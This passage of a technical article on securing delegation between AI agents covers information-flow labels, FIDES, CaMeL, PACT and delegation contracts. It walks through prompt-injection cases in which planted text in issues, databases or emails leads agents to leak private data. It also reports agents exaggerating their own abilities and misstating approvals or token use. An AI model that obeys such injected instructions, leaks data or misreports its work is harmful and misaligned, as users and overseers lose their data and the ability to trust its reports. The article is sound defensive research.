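In March 2026 attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to many companies' models, with code that stole passwords and access keys. According to the project's maintainers, the attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, the public Python package index, bypassing the project's normal build process. A client that required provenance from that process would have rejected both versions, and a lockfile that named an earlier release would have kept them out of routine installations. Many developers receive LiteLLM only because another package depends on it, so a company searching for the two versions would need SBOMs that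 list dependencies at every depth.

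## Keeping data classifications attached to data

Even a genuine charting tool can receive figures that nobody meant it to have. C's call contains only a title and the values 41, 44 and 47, with nothing to show that these are unpublished revenue figures. A data label would add that information. It applies to one piece of data in one task, whereas the dataset sensitivity element in an AI SBOM describes the data behind a model. Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, attaches labels to data, copies them to anything a program derives from that data, and checks them before the program acts.

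### Confidentiality and integrity

A confidentiality label specifies who may see a piece of data, and an integrity label specifies how far the data may influence an agent's actions. An "untrusted" label means only that someone outside the trusted group could have written the data, which may still be accurate.

| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished ledger | Confidential | Trusted |
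| Exchange rates from a public website | Public | Untrusted |
| The company's own published annual report | Public | Trusted |
| A customer's email with account details | Confidential | Untrusted |

Integrity labels protect against prompt injection, but a program can detect some attacks only by checking both integrity and confidentiality labels. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on coding assistants in which a stranger posts an issue in a public code repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent with access to both reads the issue and publishes the private material as a comment. Labels mark the agent's context as both untrusted and private, and a policy can stop an agent in that state from posting anywhere public. The policy doesn't interrupt an agent that works only on public repositories, because its context never becomes private.

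### How a file loses its label

A file's label is usually stored separately from its text, in the file's properties or in the system that holds the file. When A's connector reads the ledger, the host copies the text into the model's context, where it joins the user's request and earlier tool results in a single stream of tokens. The model then writes new text that doesn't show which inputs the model used. If A writes "sales rose in all three regions", the sentence reveals the results but contains no ledger figure that a filter could match.

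Developers can label data "confidential" in the prompt, but the model may leave the label out of a summary or ignore it after a prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem. For now, a program outside the model can only assume that an output carries the labels of everything the model read.

### The rule for combining labels

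Labels form an ordering. On a simple scale, public is below internal and internal is below confidential, while untrusted is below trusted. If a program or model derives z from inputs x₁ to xₙ, the labels of z are

C(z) = C(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ C(xₙ)

I(z) = I(x₁) ⊓ … ⊓ I(xₙ)

where C is confidentiality and I is integrity. The symbol ⊔ stands for the least upper bound, the lowest level that is at least as strict as every input's level. The symbol ⊓ stands for the greatest lower bound, which on a simple scale is the lowest integrity among the inputs.

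A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. The least upper bound is then the set of readers who appear on every input's list. Suppose the company lets its finance team, its auditor and B's firm read the ledger extract, and A converts the revenue into euros:

| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger extract | Finance team, auditor, B's firm | Trusted |
| Public exchange rates | Anyone | Untrusted |
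| Revenue in euros | Finance team, auditor, B's firm | Untrusted |

The converted revenue keeps the ledger's restrictions because a reader could use it to calculate the original figures, but it loses the ledger's trusted status because whoever controls the exchange-rate website could have changed the result.

When A sends these figures to B for the chart, the check passes because B's firm is on the list. B adds its own public template, and the chart inherits the figures' label. If B tries to pass the figures to C, the check fails because C's deployer is not on the list. B would have to ask the company for permission or clean the data itself. When the chart comes back, A can place it in the report but should not follow any instructions in the chart's text.

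Data can also leak through a decision. If C calls an outside service only when revenue has fallen, the call reveals the drop even if its arguments contain no figures. *SPA* (2026), a design that checks an agent's plan before the plan runs, therefore adds the condition's label to the labels of the inputs. This prevents the leak but restricts more calls.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, keeps the labels in an ordinary program around the model:

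1. A tool returns a result, and the program labels it, field by field if necessary.
2. If a field has a stricter label than the model's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have an isolated second model extract something from it, or open it. Opening it gives the whole context the stricter label.
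4. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels of the call and its arguments.

FIDES has two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the tool call. The agent may send data only to recipients who have permission to read it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and attacks hidden in the data that agents read. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The protection therefore came from the checks, while the variables helped the agent finish more of its work:

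| Tasks completed without an attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks. The ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 percentage points.

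Labelling would be harder for a company than it was for the researchers, who marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark ever hid an attack in it. No company has a list of where attacks will appear. The researchers also created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the test gives better evidence about hijacked agents than about leaked secrets. FIDES does not cover leaks through an agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues considered a rule to cover them but found it too restrictive for practical use.

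A later system from the same group, PRUDENTIA, gives the model the labels and policies in advance so it can plan around them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues measured how often agents needed a person's approval in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). These figures assume people approve every harmless request and refuse every harmful one, although Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent prompts make people careless.

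### CaMeL and the hand-over between agents

Google DeepMind's CaMeL also uses two models, but it fixes the plan earlier. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short Python program for the task. A "quarantined" model reads emails, web pages and other retrieved text but cannot call privileged tools. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the policy before each tool call. Retrieved text can determine which branch of the program runs but cannot add a step.

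A fixed plan works better for the quarterly report than for a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list". Plans also get long when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that such plans needed an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates to another. The researchers built a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

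The coordinator and the database agent followed their original plans, but the coordinator put the retrieved text into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because the text lost its untrusted status when it passed between agents. A plain A2A message from A to B could cause the same problem if A mixed its instructions with text from a web page.

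Multi-CaMeL sends an agent its instructions and data separately. The agent's privileged model receives the instructions, and the data arrives in variables that keep their labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

| Average over five models | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, multi-agent version of AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
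| Change in tasks completed, AssetOpsBench | – | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |

Each model faced 949 attacks in each configuration. AssetOpsBench is a separate benchmark in which a coordinator delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less there, about 14 points with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but this does not show that it is immune, because the benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the defence.

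None of these tests included policies on who may receive data. They show that multi-CaMeL stops agents from following instructions in retrieved text, but they do not measure how well it keeps a ledger secret. The design can also carry confidentiality labels if every agent runs the interpreter. For the quarterly report, B's firm and C's deployer would have to install it.

### PACT and the role of each argument

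Suppose A emails the finished report to the chair of the board. The body may contain exchange rates from a website, but the recipient's address must come from the user. A policy that labels the whole call safe or unsafe would either block a useful email or allow an address from a web page to be used.

PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), which Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, introduced in May 2026, assigns each argument a role:

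| Role | Example | Typical risk if a web page supplies the value |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Email recipient, upload address | Data goes to an attacker |
| Command | Shell command, database query | The attacker's code runs |
| Credential | Password, access key | The agent acts through the wrong account |
| Content | Email body, report text | The text may be wrong or offensive |
| Selector | Which file to open | The agent uses the wrong file |
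| Control | A setting that makes a file public | The call has an unintended effect |

For each value, PACT records every source that contributed to it and the lowest trust level among them. Before a call, it checks that each argument meets the minimum trust level for its role and has no forbidden sources. An agent can therefore take the body of an email from a web page, but not the recipient.

In 17 small test cases with correct roles and origins supplied in advance, PACT allowed every harmless call and blocked every attack. The researchers' version of CaMeL also blocked every attack but allowed only a third of the harmless calls. Their version of FIDES blocked some harmless calls and allowed some attacks. The comparison understates what FIDES can do. Fan and colleagues describe it as judging whole calls, but Costa and colleagues explain that it can require a trusted recipient while accepting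 an untrusted message.

Fan and colleagues then ran PACT on AgentDojo with roles and origins inferred by software:

| Tasks completed | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on all five models, and PACT did so on the last three. Fan and colleagues report PACT's security on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another. The test is better for comparing usefulness than security, because only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded without a defence.

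Two further experiments each removed one part of the design. Without roles, PACT completed 40% of harmless work, down from 100%. Without tracking origins from one step to the next, its security fell from 100% to 80%. The checks take less than 0.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Labelling is the weak point. On 20 real MCP tools, the software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right origin 77.4% of the time.

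PACT mainly protects against outsiders who try to steer an agent. In C's call to the charting tool, the revenue figures are content, and a rule that only requires trustworthy content would allow them. C's deployer could put the ledger on the forbidden list for that argument, but this would work only if C knew that the figures came from the ledger.

### When almost everything becomes restricted

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels spread. Under the combining rule, an output's label must be at least as strict as the label on each of its inputs. If A reads one line of the ledger and keeps it in its context, everything A writes afterwards is confidential, even answers unrelated to the ledger. FIDES's results show the effect on performance, with the ordinary agent's success rate on Slack tasks falling from 93.3% to 20.0% when label checks were on.

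Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulation without language models to test how much improving system design could help. They spread tasks of 20 tool calls over different networks of agents and measured the share of calls that introduced or ran with a "high" label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Direct links keep data away from agents that do not need it, but they give a company more connections to monitor. Linking every pair takes 10 connections for five agents and 190 for 20.

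Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread further, but no layout stopped it. The simulation may overstate the harm, because it counts every call with a high label as a loss, while a real policy would allow many of those calls. For example, the label would not stop A from writing to the finance team after reading the ledger.

Developers can also slow the spread of labels by tracking data more finely. A program can label each field of a result separately, or estimate which inputs influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the influential inputs and has the model answer again from those alone, so the answer needs only their labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) attaches a confidence score to each label and distinguishes text that reappears in an output from text that only influenced a decision. These methods depend on estimates, and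 a wrong estimate could remove the label from a secret.

Isolated processing keeps sensitive text away from the main model. A could ask a separate model to total the ledger's revenue, store the total in a variable and pass it to the report template without seeing it. FIDES can also limit the isolated model's answer to a yes or no, which leaves very little room for a hostile instruction. The limit does less for confidentiality, because a one-word answer to "Did the company make a loss?" may be the most valuable part of the report before the results are public.

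To publish its results, however, the company has to declassify them, which means that someone with the authority to do so deliberately lowers their confidentiality label. The finance director might release the finished report while the ledger behind it stays confidential. If A could make this decision, an attacker could use prompt injection to make it too. Microsoft's sample policy for sending a message therefore lets the agent widen the audience only if no untrusted data has influenced the call. If untrusted data has influenced it and the channel has members who are not permitted readers, the system asks a person.

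Declassification can also be too broad. Kolluri and colleagues let users mark untrusted data as trusted, so that one decision about a to-do list can replace ten separate approvals. They do not let users declassify data in the same way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the recipient and the situation. A finance director may be willing to send revenue figures to the auditor but not to a charting vendor, and can make that distinction when approving each call separately.

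### Labels between companies

Inside one company, a single program can attach, combine and check all the labels. Once A's data reaches B's firm, another company's program has to do this, and it may use a different scale. For example, the first company might label data public, internal, confidential or restricted, while B's firm uses only open and private.

A translation is safe if the new label never admits a reader whom the old one excluded. "Restricted" cannot become "private" if every employee of B's firm may read private files. B's software should also treat any label it does not recognise as its strictest one, even though this will sometimes block harmless work. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling data among several agents, is similarly cautious. When its sources give conflicting labels, it keeps them all.

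B can also ignore a label completely. Encryption can keep data from B until B has permission to open it, but afterwards A has no technical control over copies on B's machines. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) argues that a restriction has to keep its meaning at every interface, so a limit on recipients must still bind the agents and tools further down the chain. Between companies, this requires a label and either a contract or a trusted system at the receiving end. If B logged the label, the log is evidence that B's firm had a warning, even if B ignored it.

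Labels can themselves reveal information. "Unpublished results, release Thursday" reveals to B's firm when the company will report, and a label that lists permitted readers may expose the names of people working on a merger. Microsoft's example label contains the account identifiers of individual readers. A company could keep the full list internally and send out a less detailed label, such as "do not pass on", but B would then have to ask before involving C.

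*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that reviews sensitive records before their release and answers only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", because an explanation might disclose the protected information. This is safer, but B can't tell from "BLOCKED" whether to remove one figure or abandon the request.

### Sensitivity labels in MCP and A2A

MCP has annotations for what a tool does, but no standard annotation for how sensitive its data is. A server can state whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the server omits an annotation, the client should assume the riskier value. An untrustworthy server can supply false values.

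In March 2026, there were five open proposals for more annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The closest to a data label is SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations, which contributors from GitHub and OpenAI wrote after running into gaps in their own MCP systems. It would let servers annotate the data they return as well as the tools they offer. Sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall, so the labels would spread unless users also had a way to declassify data. The proposal is listed as a draft.

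Microsoft's prototype works without a change to the protocol. It puts labels in `_meta`, a field that MCP reserves for extra information. With readable names in place of account identifiers, C's call to the charting tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "draw_chart",
  "arguments": { "title": "Revenue", "values": [41, 44, 47] },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$.arguments.values": {
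        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": ["finance-team", "auditor", "firm-b"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A policy engine in C's host could stop the call, because neither C's deployer nor the charting vendor is on the list. GitHub's MCP server can already return simpler labels if a client asks for them, marking files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and files from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub's command-line coding agent can enforce the labels for some of that server's tools, but only as an experimental feature. For servers that return no labels, Microsoft has published a gateway that adds them, though someone has to write labelling rules and choose a policy for each tool.

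An ordinary MCP client does not act on a `_meta` key it does not recognise. If C's host is such a client, the call goes ahead and the label has no effect. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a common format, which would let more clients read the labels but would not force them to act on them.

According to Zhou and Zhang, A2A, which carries the earlier hand-overs, standardises endpoint authentication and coarse-grained scopes. These determine whether B may connect and roughly what it may do, but neither can mark one table in a message as confidential. A and B could agree on their own label and send it with the figures, but C would receive the figures without the label unless B and C had the same agreement.

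## What a delegation contract says

A delegation contract sets out, in a form that programs can read, what the ledger figures are for, how much C may spend and whether it may involve another agent. C could not learn these terms from a "confidential" label, which shows only that the figures need care.

### The terms of a contract

| Term | In the quarterly report | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
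| Purpose | Prepare the third-quarter report | An agent using the ledger for an unrelated job |
| Allowed actions and resources | Read one quarter of the ledger, write a draft, make a chart | An agent changing the ledger because its login happens to permit it |
| Data rules | Only listed readers may receive ledger figures | Figures reaching a company that nobody approved |
| Models and tool versions | A named model release; charting tool 2.3.1 | A cheaper model or an altered tool doing the work |
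| Budget | $5 | Runaway costs |
| Deadline | 18:00 | A late report, or an agent that keeps its access after the job |
| Further delegations | Two | A long chain of unknown agents |
| Approvals | The finance director approves any new reader | A serious step that no person has considered |
| Evidence to return | Versions used, costs, a record of each hand-over | A finished chart with no record of who made it |
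| Breach | Stop, return partial work, tell the user | An agent carrying on after it has broken a limit |

The budget has to cover the whole chain, because agents that each stay within their own limit can overspend together. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company with five service agents that could each approve payments of up to $20 to a customer. The company's cap was $40 per customer per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, individually permitted payments added up to more than the cap. The quarterly report would have the same problem if A, B and C each treated the $5 as their own.

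Data rules matter because agents rarely ask who is behind a request. In another of the simulations, a specialist agent with access to restricted records received a request from a second agent, which was acting for someone without permission to see them. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. After the researchers changed the workflow so that the requester's permissions travelled with the task, nothing leaked in 20 runs, all with the same model.

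Permitted actions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak a file. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore lets a contract prohibit combinations of actions and checks each request against what the agents have already done in the session. Muruaga also recommends enforcing approvals with a program outside the model, because a rule such as "always ask before deleting" is unreliable if it appears only in the prompt. For the most serious steps, a contract can require approval from several parties, such as two of three directors. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes this among its types of delegation, along with limits on scope, conditions and the length of the chain.

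### A contract for the quarterly report

The record below is an illustration. Its field names are invented and belong to no standard.

```json
{
  "contract_id": "example-q3-report",
  "purpose": "Prepare the Q3 report for the finance director",
  "allowed_actions": ["read", "write draft", "make chart"],
  "allowed_resources": ["ledger: Q3 only"],
  "forbidden": ["publish", "change the ledger"],
  "data_rules": {
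    "ledger_figures": {
      "label": "confidential",
      "readers": ["finance-team", "auditor", "firm-b"],
      "delete_copies": "when the task ends"
    }
  },
  "models": ["ExampleLM, September 2026"],
  "tools": ["charting tool 2.3.1, package digest 7c1e…"],
  "budget_usd_whole_chain": 5,
  "deadline": "2026-10-14T18:00:00Z",
  "further_delegations": 2,
  "approvals": {
    "new reader of ledger figures": "finance director",
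    "finished report": "finance manager"
  },
  "evidence": ["hand-overs", "model and tool versions", "costs"],
  "on_breach": "stop, return partial work, tell the user"
}
```

B has to read the terms together. The delegation limit lets B involve C, but the list of readers leaves out C's deployer, so B would need the finance director's approval before sending C any ledger figures. If B received only the delegation limit, it could send C the figures without knowing that it had broken a rule.

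The user would probably write only the purpose, budget, deadline and delegation limit, and the company would supply the rest. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) suggests keeping limits that several contracts share in a separate document with its own version number. The company could then update its list of approved tools once instead of editing every contract. Each contract should name the version of that document, so that an investigator can see which tools the company had approved at the time.

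A contract also has to deal with cases that its author did not foresee. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent act alone when an action is clearly within the terms, ask when it is at the boundary, and escalate or refrain when it is outside. Software often has to estimate whether an action fits terms written in ordinary language. In that case, the agent may take action a only if

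P(a meets all the terms) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. A could choose the chart's colours with little certainty that the user would approve, but would need to be much surer before sending figures to another company.

### Contracts in the LLM Delegate Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, added delegation contracts to the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), a protocol for passing tasks between agents. By coincidence, the published example also involves a quarterly report:

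| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Contract identifier | ctr-7f3a… |
| Objective | Summarize the quarterly report |
| Success criteria | At most 300 words; include revenue figures |
| Failure policy | `fail_closed` |
| Budget | 6,000 tokens and $0.05 |
| Safety constraints | No speculative projections |
| Maximum delegation depth | 2 |
| Deadline | 15 March 2026, 18:00 UTC |

The failure policy determines how the delegator's software handles a result that breaks the contract. Under `fail_closed`, the software rejects the result and reports an error, with the delegate's work attached as partial output. Under `fail_open`, it accepts the result and logs the violation.

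In Prakash's example, a delegate with a limit of 6,000 tokens uses 8,200. The delegator's software detects the excess and returns a `CONTRACT_VIOLATED` error with the summary attached. The delegator can then read the summary, override the rule or try a cheaper delegate. The software checks token use only when the result arrives, so it can refuse the summary but cannot stop the delegate from exceeding the limit.

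Adding the contract made the message that submits a task 54% larger, from 972 to 1,497 bytes. The increase is tiny compared with the text that language models usually exchange, and checking the deadline and budget took less than a millionth of a second, so message size and checking time are poor reasons to leave a contract out.

The protocol does not force the delegate to comply. A delegate that does not understand contracts ignores the field and carries out the task as usual, and one that understands them can still misreport its token use. The success criteria are free text that no program checks, and the software records the maximum delegation depth without enforcing it. Enforcing a depth of two would limit only the length of the chain, so A could still give pieces of the work to 20 agents at once. The example also has no separate fields for data rules, acceptable models and tools, or approvals,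 which an investigator would need after a leak.

### Enforcing a contract before each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a much stricter design. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools. It must submit each tool call with a mathematical proof that the call complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the call runs only if the proof is correct.

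Their example is a contract between a family and a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee. In the example session, a hostile email asks the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries, but cannot prove that the address is an approved recipient, so the call never runs. Once the agent proves it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

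A $5 budget and a list of permitted readers would be easy to express in this system. "A clear chart" would be harder, so the parties would have to choose a judge in advance, such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, and accept its decision. The guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of the tools. If the charting tool copied its inputs and the vendor's description omitted this, a correct proof based on that description would not prevent the copying. The system also enforces the contract's terms strictly even when they are badly chosen. Ciliberto and colleagues' design covers one agent under one contract, so it does not yet extend to a chain like A, B and C.

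### Asking for evidence

A contract can be useful without enforcement, because agents tend to supply the evidence it requires. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) gave coding agents ten small tasks, sometimes as ordinary requests and sometimes as contracts with limits and required evidence. All 64 runs passed hidden tests and stayed within their limits, so the experiment could not show whether contracts improve the work itself.

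The contracts did make the work easier to review. Reviewers rated the evidence higher in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none.

| Included in the agent's report | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with a fixed report template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All four agents that received the template reported remaining risks, as it instructed. No agent reported them under the ordinary contract, which had no such instruction. Tasks delegated with contracts used 13% more tokens and took 38% more time than ordinary requests. The reviewers were language models from the same family as the agents, so human reviewers might value the extra evidence differently.

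For the quarterly report, this suggests that the company should ask explicitly for tool versions and the names of other agents, because B has no reason to volunteer that it used C.

### When agents describe themselves

Before A agrees a contract with B, it has to choose B. Agents often advertise their own abilities, and Prakash tested what happens when a delegator believes them. The simulation had ten delegates with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three exaggerated it by 0.35 to 0.45. The delegator assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules:

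| How the delegator chose | Average quality of the results |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 |

Choosing by self-reported scores was worse than choosing at random because the three agents with inflated scores ranked highest and received every task. The simulation used the true scores as its attested scores, so 0.95 is what perfect verification could achieve. LDP does not yet have a system for issuing or checking attested scores.

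The result also depends on how many delegates exaggerate and by how much. Prakash tried 36 settings, and choosing delegates by self-reported score did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of delegates exaggerated by a medium or large amount. In the other 26, it still never did as well as choosing by attested score.

A test with real models gives weaker support. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted version had the highest claimed quality, so it received all ten tasks. Its answers averaged 8.90 out of 10, while random choice and choice by attested quality both averaged 9.30. Because there were only ten tasks and Sonnet both answered questions and judged the answers, the 0.4-point difference could easily be due to chance or bias in the judging.

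*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) explains why false claims can spread. If buyers cannot tell good agents from bad ones, a provider earns nothing extra by making its agent reliable. Good providers then cut their effort or leave the market, as sellers of good used cars do when buyers fear getting a "lemon". Delegators can respond by setting test tasks with known answers, asking for independent evaluations or keeping records of past work. In Mittal's model, honest agents can distinguish themselves if a weak agent gains less by exaggerating than the extra cost of keeping up the pretence. This result is theoretical and depends on having tasks whose answers someone can check.

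An agent can misjudge its abilities without intending to deceive. In one of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents bid for a contract review by rating themselves, and only one had access to the policy the review required. The work went to an agent without that access in 149 of 240 runs. Removing time pressure reduced these errors by 57 percentage points, so self-ratings were only part of the cause.

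Similar caution applies to other self-declared metadata, such as an SBOM, a tool's version number, a model's name or a statement that an agent has deleted its copies. The risk is greatest where a false entry brings a reward. B's firm has little to gain by misstating a font library's version, but it could win work by claiming to use a better model or by hiding a subcontractor.

LDP's labels for quality scores show whether the delegate reported the score itself, the protocol's software observed it, a trusted organisation attested to it or an outside benchmark measured it. A record of the chart could use similar labels to distinguish "version 2.3.1, according to the vendor" from "version 2.3.1, digest checked by C's host".

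Adding more fields does not solve the problem if nobody checks them. When Ma and colleagues added approval details to a simulated sales record, 12 of 30 runs ended with an email that misstated whether a discount had approval, compared with 9 of 30 without the extra fields. They suggest that agents may treat a completed field as proof that someone checked it. The difference is too small to establish this, but the possibility is a reason to link an approval field to the approver's own record.

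### Who answers for C's work

Suppose the company's contract with B's firm prohibits keeping the ledger figures, and C's deployer keeps them anyway. C's deployer never agreed to that contract, so it may not have broken any agreement unless B's firm put the same rule in its own contract with C's deployer. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A may also be unable to monitor C directly, because B's firm may want to keep its supplier secret or the agents may use incompatible monitoring systems.

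They propose making each party responsible for all the work it accepted, including any it passed on. B checks C's work, obtains a signed statement from C and sends it to A with the chart. B also signs a summary of C's performance, which might include the quality of the result and the resources C used. A then checks B's own work and whether B checked C properly. If C causes a loss, A claims against B, which can then claim against C. In practice these claims would be between companies, since the law does not generally treat an agent as a person who can be liable.

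Checking at every hop also limits the build-up of ordinary mistakes. Mittal calculates that if three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final result is right about 61% of the time.

This arrangement relies heavily on B to check C's work, which B may lack the skill to do. B also has a reason to approve the work, because it would have to answer for any failure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify B's checking process. They also suggest adding a field to the A2A task so that the evidence is agreed before work starts. The field would list each required item, the program that must validate it and whether it needs a signature. An agent that could not provide the evidence would have to decline the job.

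In a long chain, even a careful user cannot inspect every agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. B's firm might accept liability for a trusted subcontractor but ask before using an unfamiliar one.

They also want contracts to protect the delegate, with compensation if the delegator cancels and a way to renegotiate after unexpected events. If A sent B the data at 17:50, for example, it would be unfair to penalise B for missing the 18:00 deadline. None of these proposals comes with an experiment, so it is unclear how well agents or companies would follow them.

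### Checking a subtask against its purpose

A program can easily check whether C spent more than $5. It is much harder to check whether "clean this table" serves the purpose of preparing a quarterly report. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, separates the two kinds of check. A central service, which is not a language model, examines every hand-over for seven properties:

| Property | What the service checks | Type of check |
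|---|---|---|
| Narrowing authority | No agent passes on more authority than it received | Exact |
| Preserving intent | The subtask fits the user's original goal | Probabilistic |
| Preserving policy | Every original rule still applies | Exact |
| Traceability | An investigator can follow an action back to the user | Exact |
| Containment | Agents can do only a limited amount after a violation comes to light | Exact |
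| Allowed calls | The agent calls only listed functions | Exact |
| Allowed outputs | The agent returns only listed types of result | Exact |

Patil described the six exact properties in a formal language, TLA+, and used a model checker to explore every state the design could reach. The checker found no violations in 2.7 million states. This is good evidence that the rules work together as intended within the model, but the model does not cover intent, and the actual software could still contain errors.

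To check intent, the service first searches the subtask for suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the subtask contradicts the user's goal. A final rule overrides the model's finding of a contradiction if the subtask contains harmless-sounding words, such as "verify", and no suspicious ones.

Before fine-tuning, the small model detected only 1.7% of malicious subtasks. After Patil fine-tuned it on 190 examples of government delegations, it detected 88.3% when tested on examples held back from training. It also wrongly flagged 12.3% of harmless subtasks, although the override removed these false alarms in the full system. An attacker could exploit the override with harmless-sounding words. In a separate stress test, the intent check caught only 13% of carefully reworded attacks.

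Some subtasks contain too little information for any check of their wording to work. Patil gives eight examples, including "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean community support or selling personal data to insurers. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious user can also split a harmful project into subtasks that each look harmless.

In Patil's main test of 516 scenarios, the exact checks on calls and outputs caught all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms on 366 harmless cases, even without the intent check. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the checks would handle unfamiliar attacks, because Patil designed both the attacks and the defence, and built the attack categories so that at least one of the checks could catch them. If C sent confidential figures to an approved charting tool and received an ordinary image, the wording, the call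 and the output could all pass the checks.

In Muruaga's approach, whoever starts the task declares its purpose as a list of permitted resources and actions, along with resources that are always off limits. A program then compares each request with the list, without judging the wording. To simulate an attacker who already controlled the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into an agent's work. The purpose check reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The full system also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

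For the quarterly report, the company could keep the sentence "prepare the Q3 report" for people to read and also translate it into limits that programs can enforce, such as the ledger for that quarter, three permitted actions and a list of readers. A request from C to read last year's payroll would then fail, even if C gave a reasonable-sounding explanation.

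## Carrying the contract from one agent to the next

The limits in the user's contract can restrain C only if they reach the program that checks C's requests. With ordinary credentials, the limits reach A but go no further.

### Where the contract ends today

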